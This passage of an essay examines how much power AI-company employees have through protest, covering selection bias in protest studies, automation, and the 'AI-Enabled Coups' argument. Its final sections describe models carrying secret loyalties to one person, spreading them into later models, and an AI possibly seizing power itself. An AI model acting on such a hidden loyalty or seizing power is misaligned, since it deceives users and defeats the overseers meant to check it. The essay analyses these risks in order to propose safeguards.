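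The best evidence on outcomes comes from a different kind of dispute, in which an employer's or platform's AI harmed its own workers. In *No Simple Fix*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) started with 577 reports in a public database of AI failures and kept 71 such cases. They looked for combinations of conditions that went with a fix, meaning that the employer repaired the system, stopped using it or compensated the workers.

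When workers who were in high demand or had a protected profession objected to how an algorithm managed them, employers fixed six of seven harms. At Stanford's medical centre, for example, an algorithm had given only 7 of 5,000 Covid vaccine doses to medical residents, who protested in an open letter. Workers without recognised expertise did best when they took legal action. These results support Belfield's view that scarcity gives staff power, but the groups are tiny, and most of the employers did not develop AI. A hospital can also correct a vaccine list more easily than an AI developer can give up a military contract.

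### The decisions that nobody protested

These collections share a selection problem because researchers can count only disputes that attract attention. About 58% of the actions in the Collective Action in Tech archive through 2020 took place at seven American companies. When Abdalla compared his list with the archive, only about 40% of the actions overlapped. Part of the gap arises because he included individuals, but each list probably also missed protests that the other found.

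A complaint's outcome also affects whether researchers learn of it. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan warn that an internal complaint often becomes public only after the employer has resolved it, because companies like to show that they handle problems well. All three internal complaints by skilled workers about algorithms that managed them ended in a fix, but this may only mean that unsuccessful complaints stayed private.

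Writers also tend to choose successes as examples. Boag and colleagues describe three campaigns in detail: the Maven protest, a pledge by 2,843 technology workers not to help build a registry of Muslims, and opposition to police use of facial recognition. All three ended roughly as the protesters wanted, but the staff's contribution is hard to measure. The Trump administration never pursued the registry, and nobody knows whether it would have done so without the pledge. In June 2018, about 500 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to police. Amazon suspended those sales two years later, after millions of people protested the murder of George Floyd, so a study of outcomes in 2019 would have counted the employees' letter as a failure.

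The largest gap in the evidence concerns decisions that staff disliked but never organised against. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, a major safety decision that did not lead to a staff protest as well known as those over military contracts. The Next Web reported that outside critics cited the change that November in a statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Anthropic's employees may have agreed with the decision, objected in private, or thought a protest was hopeless. The lack of a famous letter is equally consistent with all three. Sometimes staff do not know there is anything to protest, just as one of OpenAI's directors learned of the early ChatGPT release in India only by chance.

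A success rate therefore depends heavily on which cases are in the denominator. As an invented example, suppose many employees dislike 100 safety decisions and organise against 20 of them. Five of these protests succeed, and the press reports those five and five others. Management also quietly drops another ten plans because it expects protests.

| What the analyst counts | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
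|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in the press | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| All organised protests | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| All decisions that many staff disliked | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| The same decisions, plus the ten abandoned plans | 15 | 110 | 14% |

The abandoned plans matter because staff pressure works best when staff don't have to use it. Talk of resignations reportedly ended OpenAI's plan for a bidding war between governments, but the public learned of this only years later. Counting famous cases can therefore overstate staff power, because it leaves out the many decisions staff never challenged, or understate it, because it leaves out plans that management was afraid to announce.

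People are more willing to organise when they think they can win, so even a complete list of protests would not show what would happen if staff challenged a decision chosen at random. Comparisons between similar disputes are more useful. Google gave way over a small military contract in 2018 and refused to do so over a larger one in 2026, and the differences between the two disputes help to explain the different outcomes. However, two cases are too few to show how often protests succeed in general.

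### Scarce researchers and the wider workforce

Belfield opened his paper with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that there were not enough researchers to go around, so "researchers individually have a lot of power". Estimates of the number of AI specialists at the time ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, depending on whom analysts counted. Newcomers could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and the best-known researchers earned millions.

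Top pay has since risen to hundreds of millions of dollars in some cases, though such packages may cover several years. Universities have trained many more specialists, as Belfield expected, but companies would not make such offers if those graduates could do the leading researchers' work.

Companies are also anxious to keep the researchers they have. According to Steinhorn, AI changes so fast that a new recruit may finish training on one model just as another replaces it. Her sources support the union and have good reason to stress how scarce they are. Rapid change also weakens their position, because it makes experienced employees' knowledge outdated. But DeepMind's reluctance to lay people off suggests that it partly agrees that they are hard to replace.

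The wider workforce is in a weaker position. A former Google engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that technology companies want to move money into AI and think it "may even be able to replace engineers". Layoffs also make staff easier to replace by giving employers experienced candidates to hire. However, Steinhorn reports that layoffs and closer surveillance have made some staff at Meta, Google and Microsoft more interested in unions.

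AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, including more than 80% at Anthropic. Engineers there also decide what to build, check the results and work out why something failed, so that figure does not show what share of them Anthropic could do without. Decrypt reported in October 2026 (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If every engineer had left that month, only about 12% of the usual changes could have gone ahead.

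That is strong evidence that DeepMind still needs engineers, but weak evidence of how many. The figure counts changes rather than hours, so a change that took an engineer five minutes to guide counts the same as one that took a week. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company used to need 1,000 engineers and AI has halved the time an engineer spends on each change. If 88% of changes still need an engineer, the company can now produce the same amount of code with 440.

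The effect on their leverage depends on how the company uses the spare time. If it keeps all 1,000 engineers and does not increase its output, more than half could walk out before the work slowed down, as long as the rest could take over. A protest by a few hundred people would then put little pressure on the company. If the company dismisses 560 engineers, each remaining one handles about 0.23% of the work, up from 0.1%, and becomes harder to do without. But the dismissed engineers know its systems and may be willing to come back during a strike. If the company keeps everyone and produces more, it would lose at least as much from a walkout as before.

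Automation may increase the most senior researchers' leverage for a while. A company can train only a few very large models a year, because computing power is expensive. When AI makes it easier to write the code for experiments, the company can try far more ideas, so it benefits more from people who know which ones are worth the computing time. These researchers keep this advantage only as long as they choose better than AI does. Automating AI research, the prospect that prompted the July letter, would include automating that choice.

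Engineers and the few irreplaceable researchers need each other in a protest. A large number of signatures shows how widely staff object, but a company that expects to need fewer engineers may not fear losing most of the signers. The researchers can do more damage by leaving, but they are also the easiest to win back with money.

### When leaders no longer need their staff

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider what could happen if AI could do all of this work. They focus on a small group seizing control of a country, but part of their argument applies inside AI companies. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order, leak it or resign. The leaders of an AI developer depend on researchers in the same way. If leaders could replace them with obedient AI systems, they could give orders that staff would have resisted.

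Their most worrying example is a secret loyalty, which would make a model serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone. In 2025, adding one to a leading model would have taken a great deal of technical work, and colleagues would probably have noticed. An executive with an automated workforce could have AI systems do it in secret. Those systems could then build the same loyalty into later models, including ones that governments and armies use.

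Full automation would reduce the loss from a walkout (L in the inequality pL + R > C) to close to zero, so management would only have to worry about its reputation.

Davidson and colleagues say that their argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. DeepMind's 88% figure suggests that developers had not reached full automation by October 2026. But a leader with bad intentions would not have to automate the whole company. A few loyal engineers with capable AI systems might be enough for one hidden project, so the rest of the staff could lose their power to stop it while the company still needed them for most other work.

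Employees are also an unreliable check. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, staff got the decision reversed by threatening to leave. If AI systems had done most of the company's research and had followed the board's lawful instructions, that threat would have mattered little, and the dismissal might have stood. The danger comes less from replacing staff than from giving one person control over the AI systems that replace them. If those systems had obeyed Altman personally, the board would have been even weaker than it was.

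This supports one of the remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose, which is for developers to train AI systems to follow the law, to refuse to help with a coup or insert secret loyalties, and to report any such request to independent people. An AI system has no job or unvested shares to lose, so in some respects it could be a better whistleblower than an employee.

Most recent staff protests concerned decisions that were legal. Google's employees objected to lawful military contracts, and an AI system trained only to obey the law would have carried out the work. Davidson and colleagues describe a similar case, in which engineers want an AI replacement for senior staff to follow ethical limits as well as legal ones, but management refuses because this would reduce productivity. A developer could build in broader limits, but its leaders would choose them, whereas employees decide for themselves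 what they object to.

Leaders would still face other limits. Customers can leave, courts can intervene, and rival developers with similar technology can help outsiders check a company's models. A leader would also have to trust the AI workforce. One commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of the argument, pointed out that someone who used AI to seize power could not easily use people to control the AI at the same time, which would make it easier for the AI to take power itself. That risk should deter a careful leader, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway.

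Davidson and colleagues also want people to keep a role inside the companies. They recommend that:

- separate human teams control different stages of a model's development, even when AI could do all the work
- several people review the code used to build it
- many employees know what the company's most advanced models can do and how it uses them
- employees keep their influence over AI development after the company could replace them

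The last recommendation is the hardest to implement, because a company that no longer needs its staff has little reason to listen to them. The others are more specific and would give employees a different kind of power. If the rules require a researcher's approval, she can block a hidden change even if AI could do the rest of her job. She would need access to capable AI to understand what she was approving, so Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their research tools with employees and auditors.

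These measures would slow development, as Davidson and colleagues admit, and a powerful leader could remove many of them. A requirement for human approval would therefore be safer in a law or a government contract than in a company policy like Google's weapons pledge. Staff will find it easiest to demand such a requirement while their leaving would still delay the next model. Some staff may already be thinking this way. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic had become interested in organising because they worried about corporate governance that would centralise power.
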